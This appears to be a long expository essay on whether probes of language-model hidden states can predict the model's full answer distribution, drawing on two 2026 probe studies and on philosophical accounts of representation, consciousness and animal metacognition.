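Semantic entropy reduces a model's answers to a single number, which a probe can predict in many ways. For instance, it can predict low entropy just by recognising a yes-no question. Predicting the full distribution is harder because the probe must recover which answers the model is likely to give as well as how scattered they are. Two studies from 2026 tried to predict the distribution from a single pass through the model, one for numerical answers and the other for short text answers.

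### The next number in a series

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained probes to predict how Llama-2-7B would continue a series of numbers. The prompt contained only the numbers, each followed by a comma. For each series, the researchers sampled 100 continuations at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. They took the hidden states of the last eight layers at the prompt's final token and concatenated them into a vector of 32,768 numbers as the probe's input.

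Numbers are a good test of whether hidden states contain information beyond the next token. Llama-2-7B writes numbers one digit at a time, so if the next token is a 3, the number could still be 3.1, 34.7 or 3,472. A semantic entropy probe might do well on one-word answers by detecting how spread out the first token's probabilities are, but that shortcut is much less useful for numbers.

The values ranged from thousandths to thousands, which makes an ordinary probe hard to train. An error of 1 percent is 50 on a value of 5,000 and 0.0005 on a value of 0.05, so a probe that minimises squared error would attend to the large values and neglect the small ones. Piskorz and colleagues therefore split each number y into an order of magnitude m and a scaled value r:

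m = ⌊log₁₀ |y|⌋ and r = y / 10ᵐ

For 347.2, the order of magnitude m is 2 and the scaled value r is 3.472. One small neural network assigns a probability to each order of magnitude, and a second predicts r for each order. The final prediction averages the resulting numbers for the three most likely orders, weighted by their probabilities. If the first network gives order 2 a probability of 0.9 and order 1 a probability of 0.1, and the second predicts r as 3.4 and 9.8 respectively, the final prediction is 0.9 × 340 + 0.1 × 98, or about 316.

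The probe identified the correct order of magnitude more than 90 percent of the time. This is less impressive because the earlier numbers in a series usually indicate the order of magnitude, and the paper doesn't report how often simply copying that of the last value would be correct.

A comparison on series with values between −1 and 1 is more informative. The probe predicted the model's greedy continuation with a mean squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.065 for guessing the average of the series and 0.109 for repeating its last value. Its error was lower still, at 0.006, for the mean of the 100 samples. The hidden states therefore predict the model's output much better than these simple summaries of the prompt do.

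### Errors that lean toward the truth

The greedy continuation was harder to predict than the mean, even though it involves no randomness. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this is because the model generates digits one at a time. For example, if the first decimal is 1 with probability 0.4, and 2 or 3 with probability 0.3 each, greedy decoding produces a number starting with 0.1, although the median starts with 0.2.

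The researchers also compared the predictions with the actual next value of each series. The model's greedy continuation had a mean squared error of 0.0668, and the probe trained to predict that continuation had an error of 0.0652. The probe's predictions were about as accurate as the model's continuation, even though they often didn't match it.

When the probe's prediction differed from the model's greedy output, it tended to differ in the direction of the true value, which gives a hint about what the probe reads. If the probe's deviations from the greedy output were unrelated to the model's own forecasting errors, the two squared errors would add up to about 0.082, but the probe's actual error was 0.065. The same calculation for the mean gives an expected error of about 0.062 and an actual one of 0.056.

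We would expect this pattern if the hidden states contained a forecast of the series and the model added some arbitrary variation, which the probe couldn't recover, when turning that forecast into digits. The pattern isn't conclusive, because any probe trained on squared error averages out whatever it can't predict, and averaging out arbitrary variation tends to improve a forecast. Still, the probe seems to have done worst on the part of the output that is peculiar to the model. The self-directed reading would be stronger if the probe had recovered that part too.

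Piskorz and colleagues also asked how many samples one would need to match the probe. In forecasting the true next value, the probe for the mean did about as well as an average of 20 to 25 samples. The expected squared error of an average of N samples is

E + V / N

where E is the error of the model's exact mean and V is the average variance of its output distribution. The probe's error therefore exceeded that of the exact mean by V/25 to V/20, or 4 to 5 percent of the variance. It also took 0.034 seconds per series, including the pass through the model, while drawing even one sample took 1.59 seconds. But the comparison concerns only the centre of the distribution, so it doesn't show that the probe estimates the spread as well as 20 samples would.

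### Predicting quantiles

The researchers trained a second probe to predict the spread of the model's answers as seven quantiles: 0.025, 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.975. The 0.95 quantile is the value that 95 percent of the distribution lies below. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the other six pair up into intervals that should contain 50, 90 and 95 percent of the answers. These quantiles describe the distribution in some detail without assuming it has a particular shape.

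The probe learned each quantile with a measure called the pinball loss. For a level τ, a predicted quantile q and a sampled answer y, the loss is

max( τ (y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y) )

With τ = 0.95 and a prediction of q = 10, a sample of 12 gives a loss of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, while a sample of 8 gives a loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. A sample above the prediction adds 19 times as much loss as one the same distance below it, so training raises the prediction until few samples lie above it. Raising q slightly reduces the loss by τ per unit for each sample above q and increases it by 1 − τ per unit for each sample below. These changes balance when a share τ of the samples lies below q, which is the definition of the τ-quantile.

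The intervals contained close to the intended share of Llama-2-7B's samples. Across four datasets with different ranges of values, the 50 percent intervals contained 48.2 to 52.7 percent of the samples, the 90 percent intervals 90.5 to 91.3 percent, and the 95 percent intervals 95.4 to 96.1 percent. Coverage was slightly lower for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, with 87.3 to 89.3 percent of samples inside the 90 percent intervals.

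Coverage is an average, however, so a probe can reach the right level without distinguishing series with wide distributions from those with narrow ones. If its intervals contained every sample for half of the series and 80 percent of the samples for the other half, the average would still be exactly the intended 90 percent. Piskorz and colleagues checked for this by comparing the predicted interquartile range (the distance between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles) with that of the samples, and found a strong correlation.

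Some of that correlation arises because they divided the predicted range by the predicted median and the sampled range by the sampled median, to put all series on the same scale. Suppose a probe predicts a range of 2 for every series. One series has a median of 100 and a true range of 1, and another has a median of 5 and a true range of 3. After division, the predictions are 0.02 and 0.4 and the true values are 0.01 and 0.6. These seem to agree fairly well, although the probe predicted the same range for both series. The probe in the paper was surely better than this, but the scatter plots overstate how well it tracked the spread.

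The predicted quantiles were less accurate toward the lower tail. On the dataset with values between −1 and 1, the predicted median was off by 0.05 on average, the 0.25 quantile by 0.16 and the 0.025 quantile by 0.58. An error of 0.58 is large when the medians all lie between −1 and 1. Part of it is noise in the target, because with 100 samples the 0.025 quantile depends on the two or three lowest. Even so, the predictions evidently achieved good coverage while locating the tails only roughly.

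### Noise that is visible in the prompt

The researchers generated the series from simple functions, mostly sine waves and related curves, and added random noise with a variance of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 before scaling and shifting the result. They varied the noise so that the model would be more uncertain about some series than others. But the noise level is roughly visible in the prompt. Without noise the numbers follow a smooth curve, and with a variance of 0.1 they deviate from it by about 0.3 in either direction.

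A model that represented only how noisy the series was could therefore pass the same test. Its answers would presumably vary more after a noisy series, and the probe would learn from the training samples how much spread to expect at each level of noise. This would work even if the model's spread didn't match the true noise. If the model always produced twice the spread it should, the probe would learn to double the noise, and its intervals would still contain 90 percent of the model's samples. The probe could also use the length of the series, since the prompts contained between 3 and 40 numbers and a series is harder to continue from only three.

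Neither the main text nor the appendices include the obvious control, which is to predict the spread of the model's answers from the numbers in the prompt alone. The paper's simple baselines, such as the series average and the last value, only concern the central prediction. The researchers also fitted a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for continuing a curve, to each series and used its mean as a forecast. A Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation, and comparing this with the spread of the model's samples would have shown how much of the probe's success requires the model's hidden states.

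The control matters more for these probes than for linear ones, because each has a hidden layer of 512 units and about 17 million weights, and might compute the spread itself from traces of the recent numbers in the hidden states. But a simpler design can miss information that the hidden states contain. An ordinary network with the same hidden layer, but without the split into magnitude and scaled value, had an error of 0.0255 on the greedy continuation, compared with 0.015 with the split.

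In probes trained on single layers from 16 to 32, information about the spread was distributed fairly evenly, while information about the mean was concentrated around layer 30. The signal about spread is already available halfway through the network, so it is unlikely to be just a side effect of choosing the next digit. In the same model, semantic entropy for short answers was easiest to read near the end of the network. The even distribution is consistent with the model representing the noise in the series early on, but also with it predicting its own output early.

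### Real series

Tests on real data show how far the probes depend on the kind of series they were trained on. Piskorz and colleagues collected about 45,000 sequences from 31 datasets, on subjects such as air passengers and births in the United States. They then measured how many of Llama-2-7B's samples fell inside the 90 percent intervals:

| Training data | Samples inside the 90 percent interval |
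|---|---|
| Other sequences from all 31 datasets | 88.5% |
| Real data, but none from the dataset being tested | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series only | 67.7% |

The first figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers cut many overlapping stretches from each long series and split them at random between training and test. A probe could therefore train on one part of a series and be tested on nearly the same part. The synthetic results above have the same problem. The second figure is a fairer measure of how the probe does on unfamiliar data.

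The researchers favour a mismatch in scale as the explanation for the fall to 67.7 percent. The model's samples on real data ranged from about 10⁻³ to 10¹³, while the synthetic series used for training never went above 10⁴. The probe chooses among the orders of magnitude in its training data, so it had no category for a number in the billions. The fall might instead mean that the hidden states contain no general representation of spread and that the probe had learned patterns specific to sine waves. Telling these explanations apart would require results on real series with magnitudes the probe had seen in training.

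### A distribution over meanings

Text answers have no natural scale for defining quantiles, so in *Semantic Self-Distillation*, Phillips and colleagues represented each answer as a vector. For every prompt, they sampled 32 answers at temperature 1 and embedded each with EmbeddingGemma, which gives texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. They kept 128 numbers per answer, then reduced these to the 16 directions along which the answers differed most.

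A small network, the "student", takes the hidden state at the last prompt token and predicts where the 32 points will lie. The prediction is a mixture of up to ten Gaussians, or bell-shaped clouds:

q(z | h) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here h is the hidden state and z is a position in the space of meanings. The student computes each cloud's weight πₖ, centre μₖ and spread Σₖ from h. Ideally, it would produce one tight cloud for a question that the model always answers the same way, and two for a question that the model answers sometimes with "Paris" and sometimes with "Rome". Training adjusts the student to make the sampled points as probable as possible. Unlike the high-or-low labels used to train semantic entropy probes, this method doesn't require deciding which answers mean the same.

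To get a single measure of spread from the mixture, the researchers use the Rényi entropy of order 2:

H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z)² dz

For discrete outcomes, H₂ is −ln Σ p², where p is the probability of each outcome. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, Σ p² is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, the chance that two independent draws land in the same group. H₂ is then 0.78 nats, a little below the ordinary entropy of 0.90, because squaring gives the common outcomes more weight.

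They chose this measure for a practical reason. Ordinary entropy contains the logarithm of q, and the logarithm of a sum of Gaussians doesn't simplify, so one has to approximate the integral. Squaring the sum instead gives a product for every pair of clouds, and the integral of a product of two Gaussians has an exact value:

∫ N(z; μᵢ, Σᵢ) N(z; μⱼ, Σⱼ) dz = N(μᵢ; μⱼ, Σᵢ + Σⱼ)

H₂ is therefore minus the logarithm of a sum with one term for each pair, weighted by πᵢπⱼ. In one dimension, a single cloud with a standard deviation of 1 has an H₂ of 1.27. Two such clouds with equal weights and centres 4 apart have an H₂ of 1.94. The difference of 0.67 is close to ln 2, or 0.69, the increase expected when there are two fully separate, equally likely answers instead of one. The value of H₂ depends on the units of the space, so it is only meaningful for comparing prompts.

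### How the probe types compare

Phillips and colleagues trained on 4,000 questions per dataset and tested on 1,000, using seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well each method predicted whether the model's answer at temperature 0.1 would be wrong, with Qwen3-8B judging correctness. These are the average AUROCs for TriviaQA and for MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. The MMLU averages leave out one of the seven models, SmolLM3:

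| Method | What it needs for a new question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.804 | 0.659 |
| Accuracy probe | One pass | 0.771 | 0.681 |
| Semantic entropy probe | One pass | 0.759 | 0.623 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | One pass | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Spread of the embedded answers | 32 sampled answers | 0.699 | 0.651 |

The full distribution gives no advantage at flagging errors. On TriviaQA the student does clearly worse than both simpler probes, and on MMLU every method is mediocre. One reason is that the student learns to reproduce the spread of the 32 embedded answers, which itself scores only 0.699 on TriviaQA. Much of this weakness comes from compressing the embeddings to 16 directions. With all 128 numbers per answer, the spread scores 0.757, but the student stays at about 0.70, probably because 4,000 questions are too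 few to learn a distribution in so many dimensions.

In four of the seven models, the student beat the sampled spread on TriviaQA. The gap was largest for Llama 3.2 3B (0.737 against 0.666). Phillips and colleagues attribute this partly to smoothing. When a model gives the same wrong answer 32 times, the sampled spread is practically zero, but the student may still predict some spread because the prompt resembles others that the model answers inconsistently.

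This helps in catching errors, but it fits poorly with the view that the student predicts the model's own answer distribution. The model's output distribution is narrow in such a case, so a student that predicts a wide one has the distribution wrong, even though it is right about the risk of error. It presumably picks up something like the difficulty of the question. Two other factors, which don't count against that view, also contribute to the student's lead over sampling. The sampled spread includes differences in wording, which the student can average out, and the scores in the table come from the best student design for each model. Averaged over 16 designs, the student for Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.712, still ahead of the samples, but the one for Ministral 8B fell from 0.748 to 0.721, behind the 0.743 that sampling achieved.

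### How much of the distribution the student recovers

A more direct test is whether ranking questions by the student's predicted spread gives the same order as ranking them by the spread of the sampled answers. The researchers measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks and equals 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On TriviaQA, the correlation averaged 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B, and it was close to zero for some student designs with Qwen. So although the student predicts a full distribution for every prompt, its estimate of the spread can be quite poor.

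Larger students did no better, and Phillips and colleagues conclude that the hidden state is the bottleneck. That conclusion may be premature, because the amount of training data also seems to matter. Using the last three layers instead of one raised the correlation slightly for Llama and Ministral, to 0.43 and 0.63, but lowered it to 0.20 for Qwen. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, so a student that fails on Qwen might succeed with ten times as many training questions.

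The student separates the model's answers from unrelated ones much better than it separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers paired each test prompt with either the model's own answer or an answer to another question, and scored each pair by the density that the student predicted at that answer. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for distinguishing the two kinds of pair was between 0.895 and 0.989. But an answer to another question is usually the wrong kind of answer. A student that predicted only that the answer would be a river would assign low density to a boxer's name, even with no information about which river the model would name. The AUROC fell to between 0.557 and 0.616 when the task was to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, which lie much closer together.

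The centre of the predicted distribution needs similar caution. For Ministral 8B, the student's mean was closer to the average of the 32 sampled answers than the model's low-temperature answer was, with a mean squared distance of 0.008 against 0.015. The gap was widest for questions that the model got wrong, at 0.007 against 0.018. But the average of many scattered answers is generic, so a prediction of the typical answer to that kind of question might also be close to it. For questions that the model got right, the student's mean was closer than the low-temperature answer only 49 percent of the time.

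### Precise and underspecified prompts

Comparing precise prompts with underspecified ones might seem a better test. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has one answer and "Name a Victorian novelist" has dozens, so one would expect the student to predict a narrow density for the first and a wide one for the second.

That result would still not show what the hidden state represents. The second prompt leaves more answers open, which probably makes the model vary its answer more, and the form of the question changes too. An underspecified prompt to which the model nearly always gives the same reply would be more useful. If the model named Dickens in 98 of 100 samples, the student should predict a narrow density around Dickens if the hidden state represented the model's own output distribution, but a wide one if it represented only how many novelists fit the description. In the latter case, the student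 might still predict a narrow density if it had learned from its training data that the model tends to repeat one answer.

### What the full distribution adds

Recovering a distribution rules out some simple explanations. A probe that detects only difficulty could predict that a question will get varied answers, but not that they will be centred on 340 or will mostly be names of rivers. The study of numbers is the more convincing of the two on this point, because its probes recovered the central values precisely before the model had written any digits. Information about the whole answer, not only its first token, must therefore be present in some form at the end of the prompt.

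A probe that recovers the whole answer distribution may be reading the model's forecast of the subject rather than information about the model itself. A weather forecaster's notes might give a 30 percent chance of rain and a likely range of temperatures. Someone who read the notes could predict almost exactly what the forecaster will announce that evening, including the uncertainty, but the notes are about the weather, and would still be if they listed seven quantiles instead of one. In the same way, a probe can predict a model's output in detail when the hidden state contains a detailed forecast of the next number in a series. Training makes this overlap between forecast and output almost unavoidable, because a language model learns to give each continuation the probability that the text so far warrants, so its output distribution is in effect its estimate of what comes next.

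The probe trained by Piskorz and colleagues describes the model's answers at temperature 1 partly because its training labels came from samples drawn at that temperature. If they had sampled at temperature 0.5, the probe would presumably have learned narrower intervals from the same hidden states.

A full distribution could reveal more than a single number about a model's characteristic mistakes. Phillips and colleagues came close to testing this. They took MMLU questions that make sense without the multiple-choice options, trained the student on the model's free answers, and ranked the four options by the density the student assigned to each. The correct option came first for 29 to 36 percent of the questions, depending on the model, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The models themselves answered 36 to 55 percent correctly without seeing the options.

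A more informative test of self-representation would count how often the student favoured the option that the model itself would give, especially when that option was wrong. If the student reliably picked the model's own errors, it would have to be using more than the facts or the form of the question, but a mistaken estimate of the facts stored in the hidden state would be enough to explain the result.

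## What would make the signal about the model rather than the world

The arithmetic of training explains why a forecast of the text and a model's own output distribution overlap so closely. During pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the model's average loss. Let t(y | x) be the share of passages beginning with x that continue with y, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y. The average loss after x is

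−Σ t(y | x) ln p(y | x) = H(t) + KL(t ‖ p), summed over y

H(t) is the entropy of the text, which the model can't change. KL(t ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from t and is zero only when they are equal. If a prompt continues with "tea" in 70 percent of passages and with "coffee" in the rest, a model that matches these shares has an average loss of 0.61 nats, compared with 0.76 for an overconfident model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.9. Training therefore pushes p toward t, so a hidden state that tracks the variety of answers in text will also tend to track the variety of the model's own answers.

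Suppose a model gives varied answers to 50 of 100 questions and consistent answers to the rest, and the answers in text follow the same pattern for 45 questions in each group. A hidden state that perfectly separated questions with varied answers in text from the others, but contained nothing about this model, would still predict the model's variability with an AUROC of 0.90. Neither a better probe nor more questions of the same kind would reveal that the state was about the text rather than the model. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of two properties the activations represent when the properties go together in the training data and experimenters can't change one while holding the other fixed.

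Philosophers of mind face the same problem when they ask what an animal's internal states are about. The cells a frog uses to catch flies, for instance, respond to any small black object, so it is unclear whether they represent flies or small black objects. Different accounts of content (what a state is about) appeal to the information a state carries, the function it has acquired, or how the rest of the system uses it.

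### Information

On the simplest account, a state represents whatever it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates the idea with smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. Harding turns it into a measurement. If Z is a property of the input and h the hidden state, the information that h carries about Z is

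I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

which is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. A probe's expected loss can't fall below H(Z | h), so the loss puts a lower limit on the information. If half the questions have high semantic entropy, H(Z) is 0.69 nats, and a probe with an average loss of 0.45 indicates that the hidden states carry at least 0.24 nats of information about it.

By this standard, the hidden states represent anything a probe can predict from them, including how much the model's answers vary, how much answers vary in text, and how obscure the question is. All three explanations therefore count as correct.

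It also has trouble explaining error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. But a wrong weather forecast is still about the weather. Millikan (1995) holds in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that any theory of representation has to explain how misrepresentation can occur, and her own explanation relies on function.

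### What training shaped the state to do

Roughly, the proper function of a trait is whatever it has done that explains why organisms kept reproducing it. The eyeblink reflex exists because it sometimes keeps dirt out of the eye, even if most blinks are unnecessary. Likewise, a mechanism can have the function of producing states that match some condition. A state it produces that doesn't match is a misrepresentation.

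Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, develops this approach for systems with many interacting parts. He starts with outcomes that a system produces reliably across a range of circumstances and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. A component represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system achieves such an outcome. In the frog, the correlation between cell firing and little black things explains successful feeding only when combined with the fact that little black things are usually nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without any further fact, so the cells represent nutritious flying objects.

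Pre-training a language model stabilises the outcome of giving high probability to the text that comes next. A state that tracks the spread of answers in text directly helps explain the model's success at this. A correlation with p*, the spread of answers in fact, helps explain it only because texts often get the facts right. So on Shea's account, pre-training alone would seem to give the state content about what people write rather than about what is true. Harding mentions a proposal by Mollo and Millière that later tuning gives models tasks that involve the world. If trainers reward true answers, for example, a correlation with the facts begins to explain success directly. In both cases the content is not about the model, so both belong with the world-directed reading.

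Shea also offers a fallible test, which picks out the correlation that would most improve performance if it were stronger and most harm it if it were weaker. Suppose two answers are equally common in text but the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the state tracked the text more closely, later layers could correct the imbalance, whereas tracking the model's own output more closely would preserve it. Pre-training therefore favours the reading that the signal is about the world.

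Harding points out that current models go through several stages of training with different objectives, which makes it harder to say what function a state has. For instance, developers might give a model no reward for a wrong answer and a small reward for saying "I don't know". A state that predicted when the model was about to guess would then help it earn reward. But the state's correlation with variability would explain that reward only because varied answers are often wrong, so on Shea's account the state would more plausibly represent that an answer is likely to be wrong. Training that rewarded the model for predicting its own consistency would better support the view that the state represents something about the model itself.

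### What later layers use it for

Harding combines these ideas in three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property. She offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

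To test whether a model uses information about a property, an experimenter changes the hidden state so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give the same predictions as before. If the model used the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" should favour "is" over "are". After an edit that removes information about whether the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model switched to "was", the edit must have disturbed something else.

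For answer variability, the most important property to hold fixed is how many answers are plausible. Harding suggests building such a control into the edit itself. In a simplified version of her formula, the experimenter looks for an edited state h′ that minimises

L(h′) = CE(u, gₚ(h′)) + λ CE(g_w(h), g_w(h′))

Here gₚ is a probe for the variability of the model's answers, g_w is a probe for the number of plausible answers, and CE is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The target u gives "high" and "low" a probability of one half each, so the first term removes the information about variability. The second term keeps g_w's prediction unchanged, and λ sets that term's weight.

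The method works only if the two probes have learned different things. On ordinary trivia questions they would probably learn nearly the same direction, so holding one fixed would hold the other fixed too. The experimenter would have to train and test them on questions for which the model's variability and the number of plausible answers differ. If the state concerns the world, removing its information should distort how often the model gives each answer. If it concerns the model, removing it could leave the answers unchanged but make the model worse at tasks that depend on forecasting them, such as stating how consistently it would answer.

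The criterion of misrepresentation is useful because whether a state is an error can depend on whether we read it as representing the world or the model's output. Suppose a question has many right answers and the model always gives the same one, but its hidden state indicates a wide spread. The state would then misrepresent the model's output while correctly representing the world. Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the state and checking whether the output improves, so the correction to test depends on the reading.

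This test is hard to interpret because the hidden state comes before the answers and may help cause them. If an experimenter pushes the state toward "varied" and the answers then become varied, the state matches the answers because it caused them, just as a volume knob's position matches the loudness it sets. A proper test would keep the answers fixed and change only what other parts of the model receive.

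*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. It also objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes claims about it less general. Even if both points are right, the best evidence for choosing between the readings still comes from cases where they disagree about what counts as an error.

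### Describing and directing at once

The state could describe the world or the model, but Millikan's work suggests that it could also be an instruction. She borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper can use the same grocery list as a guide to what to buy or as a record of what they bought. If the list and the bag differ, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a guide and in the list when it is a record. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive.

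Some representations both describe the world and direct action. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the call means both "there is food here" and "come here and eat". It leads directly to movement, without the chicks having to form a belief about food and combine it with a desire to eat. Millikan therefore considers such representations more primitive than pure descriptions or pure instructions, which are useful only to a creature that can combine them.

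Like the hen's call, the hidden state at the end of a prompt may have both descriptive and directive content. Earlier layers produce it from the question, and later layers turn it into probabilities. Its descriptive content could be "these answers are likely", and its directive content could be "produce answers in these proportions". Neither is the same as "I will give these answers", which describes what the model is going to do.

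Human intentions, which Millikan also treats as pushmi-pullyu representations, show what is missing. If I intend to go to the market tomorrow, the intention directs me to go, but I also rely on it as a fact about my future, for instance when I decide not to expect a delivery at home. The intention describes the same action that it directs. Millikan suggests that the brain uses one representation for both purposes, since making a second copy would be wasteful.

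In a simpler case that Shea describes, the brain sends a command to raise an arm, and other motor systems tense muscles in the legs and pelvis to keep the body balanced before any feedback from the arm arrives. The command is directive because its role is to make the arm go up. It also has the descriptive content that the arm will be up, because the balancing systems rely on the arm going up, and we could explain their success just as well if the command only indicated the movement and didn't cause it.

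A hidden state would describe the model's own answers if another part of the model used it as a sign of what those answers would be. For example, a model might begin a reply with "I could answer this in several ways" because one of its components had detected how much the model's possible answers varied. The architecture allows this, but a probe's success does not show that it happens.

After chat training, "these answers are likely in this conversation" and "I will give these answers" are true in almost the same circumstances, because the text a chat model has to continue is an assistant's reply, and developers often train the model further on replies it wrote itself. One state could therefore represent both without any part of the model treating the assistant as itself. Similarly, someone who has forgotten writing an anonymous letter could predict how it ends without recognizing themselves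 as the author.

Philosophers dispute whether calling a state pushmi-pullyu adds anything. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the core claims of teleosemantics, the family of theories that base content on function, make every representation pushmi-pullyu. If so, the label doesn't distinguish a hidden state from any other representation. Shea replies that his version avoids this result, because a purely descriptive state can contribute to so many kinds of behaviour that the only instruction it could carry would be a long list of alternatives, which would explain nothing. On that view, directive content is more plausible for states close to the output, which have a specific effect on the answer, than for states in the middle of the network that feed many computations.

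### A state about one's own states

The self-directed reading requires only that the state represent the model's output distribution, but higher-order theories of consciousness require more. According to David Rosenthal's theory, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises it, a mental state such as seeing a red apple is conscious if and only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Critics object that if this higher-order representation must itself be conscious, it needs a further representation, which leads to an infinite regress. If it can be unconscious, they find it unclear how it could make another state conscious.

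Other versions of the theory replace the thought with something less intellectual. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) lists self-models and the "perceptual reality monitor" associated with Hakwan Lau, a mechanism that in effect separates sensory signals that reflect the world from noise.

In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues used these theories to draw up a list of indicators of consciousness in AI systems. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests one of them, HOT-3. An AI meets HOT-3 if a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions guides its behaviour, and if the AI updates those beliefs through metacognitive monitoring, or monitoring of its own cognition. The paper does not try to establish whether language models are conscious.

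Rosenthal's theory requires a state that is about a mental state, with a content like "I am unsure which town it is". A state with the content "many towns could be the answer" is about towns, and one with the content "my answer would vary" is about the model's behaviour. Even clear proof that the signal represents variation in the model's own answers would fall short of Rosenthal's requirement, because an output distribution is a tendency to produce certain text, and a model could represent that tendency without representing any of its internal states. A component that rated how far to trust another hidden state would be closer to Lau's version. For HOT-3, the decoded signal would also have to change what the model believes and does.

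*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an experiment that could be adapted to language models. The experimenters gave an artificial agent a separate self-model, a component that holds a second representation of the agent's internal state. If monitoring depends on the self-model, disabling it should make the agent's confidence a worse predictor of whether it is right, without changing its performance on the task. The corresponding result in a language model would be that disabling the decoded signal makes the model worse at forecasting its own variability without changing its answers.

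### Uncertainty that guides behaviour without being represented

Research on animals gives a reason to think that an uncertainty signal can be useful without being about the animal's own mind. In a typical experiment, a macaque judges which of two lines is longer. It gets a reward for a right answer and has to wait after a wrong one, but it can also skip to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often when the comparison is harder, and some psychologists conclude that the animals know when they are uncertain.

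In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) explain the same behaviour as the animal assessing risk. It imagines pressing each response, expects little good from either, and finds skipping more attractive. Its uncertainty affects what it expects, but it has no thought about being uncertain. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers distinguishes processes that control other mental processes from those that represent them. Attention, for instance, controls perception, but nobody considers it a thought about perception.

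Experiments with capuchin monkeys provide some support. At first the monkeys did not use the option to skip well, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. A later version made them choose among six items instead of two, which lowered the success rate of guessing from half to less than 20 percent, and they began to skip hard trials. This fits the idea that capuchins simply tolerate more risk than macaques.

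Nicholson, Williams and colleagues then tested people with and without autism on a skipping task like the monkeys' and on a task in which they reported their confidence. Carruthers and Williams report that performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. The autistic participants did as well as the others at skipping but were worse at judging their confidence. If both tasks drew on people's knowledge of their own uncertainty, we would expect those who did better on one to do better on the other.

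These results are not conclusive. Carruthers and Williams concede that people could have two separate kinds of metacognition, although they see little reason to think so. Defenders of animal metacognition can reply that a mechanism is metacognitive if it checks whether other mental processes are likely to produce the right response, whatever it represents. The disagreement is partly about what "metacognition" means, but the distinction between controlling a process and representing it matters for language models however the word is defined.

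Suppose a chat model hedges whenever a hidden state indicates that many answers fit the question. The state affects behaviour, so it meets a simple version of the criterion of use. But the rule "if many answers fit, hedge" concerns only the possible answers to the question, just as the macaque's assessment concerns only the likely results of its choices. Evidence of self-representation would have to come from cases where the number of plausible answers is a poor guide to how much the model's own answers would vary, and the model's behaviour depends on that variation.

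Carruthers and Williams allow for a weaker kind of representation that the self-directed reading could use. A person who sees a shadowy shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" may be thinking about a bear without thinking of it as a bear. Similarly, a hidden state might represent a model's output distribution without representing it as the model's own. The state would still have to follow p when p and p* differ.

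### When the model and the world differ

The spreads of p and p* can combine in four ways. In these examples, every right answer is equally plausible and the model gives each of its answers equally often:

| Question | The model's answers | Entropy of p | Entropy of p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Always "Paris" | 0 | 0 |
| Name any day of the week. | All seven days | 1.95 | 1.95 |
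| Name any colour. | Always "blue", out of 11 common colours | 0 | 2.40 |
| Where was this obscure poet born? | Guesses among ten towns | 2.30 | 0 |

The capital and the days of the week can't separate the two readings, because p and p* have the same spread. The obscure birthplace can't separate them either, even though the poet was born in only one town. A model that has never learned the birthplace can at best represent that many towns are plausible. Its hidden state therefore indicates a wide spread, which misrepresents p* on the world-directed reading but is correct on the self-directed reading. A probe would produce a high score in both cases, as it would if it only detected that the name was obscure.

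Most trivia questions in the probe studies have one right answer, so the entropy of p* is close to zero for nearly every question. A hidden state that tracked this entropy perfectly would be almost constant, and therefore useless for predicting how much the model's answers vary. The world-directed reading can explain why probes succeed on these questions only if the hidden state is a fallible estimate of which answers are plausible.

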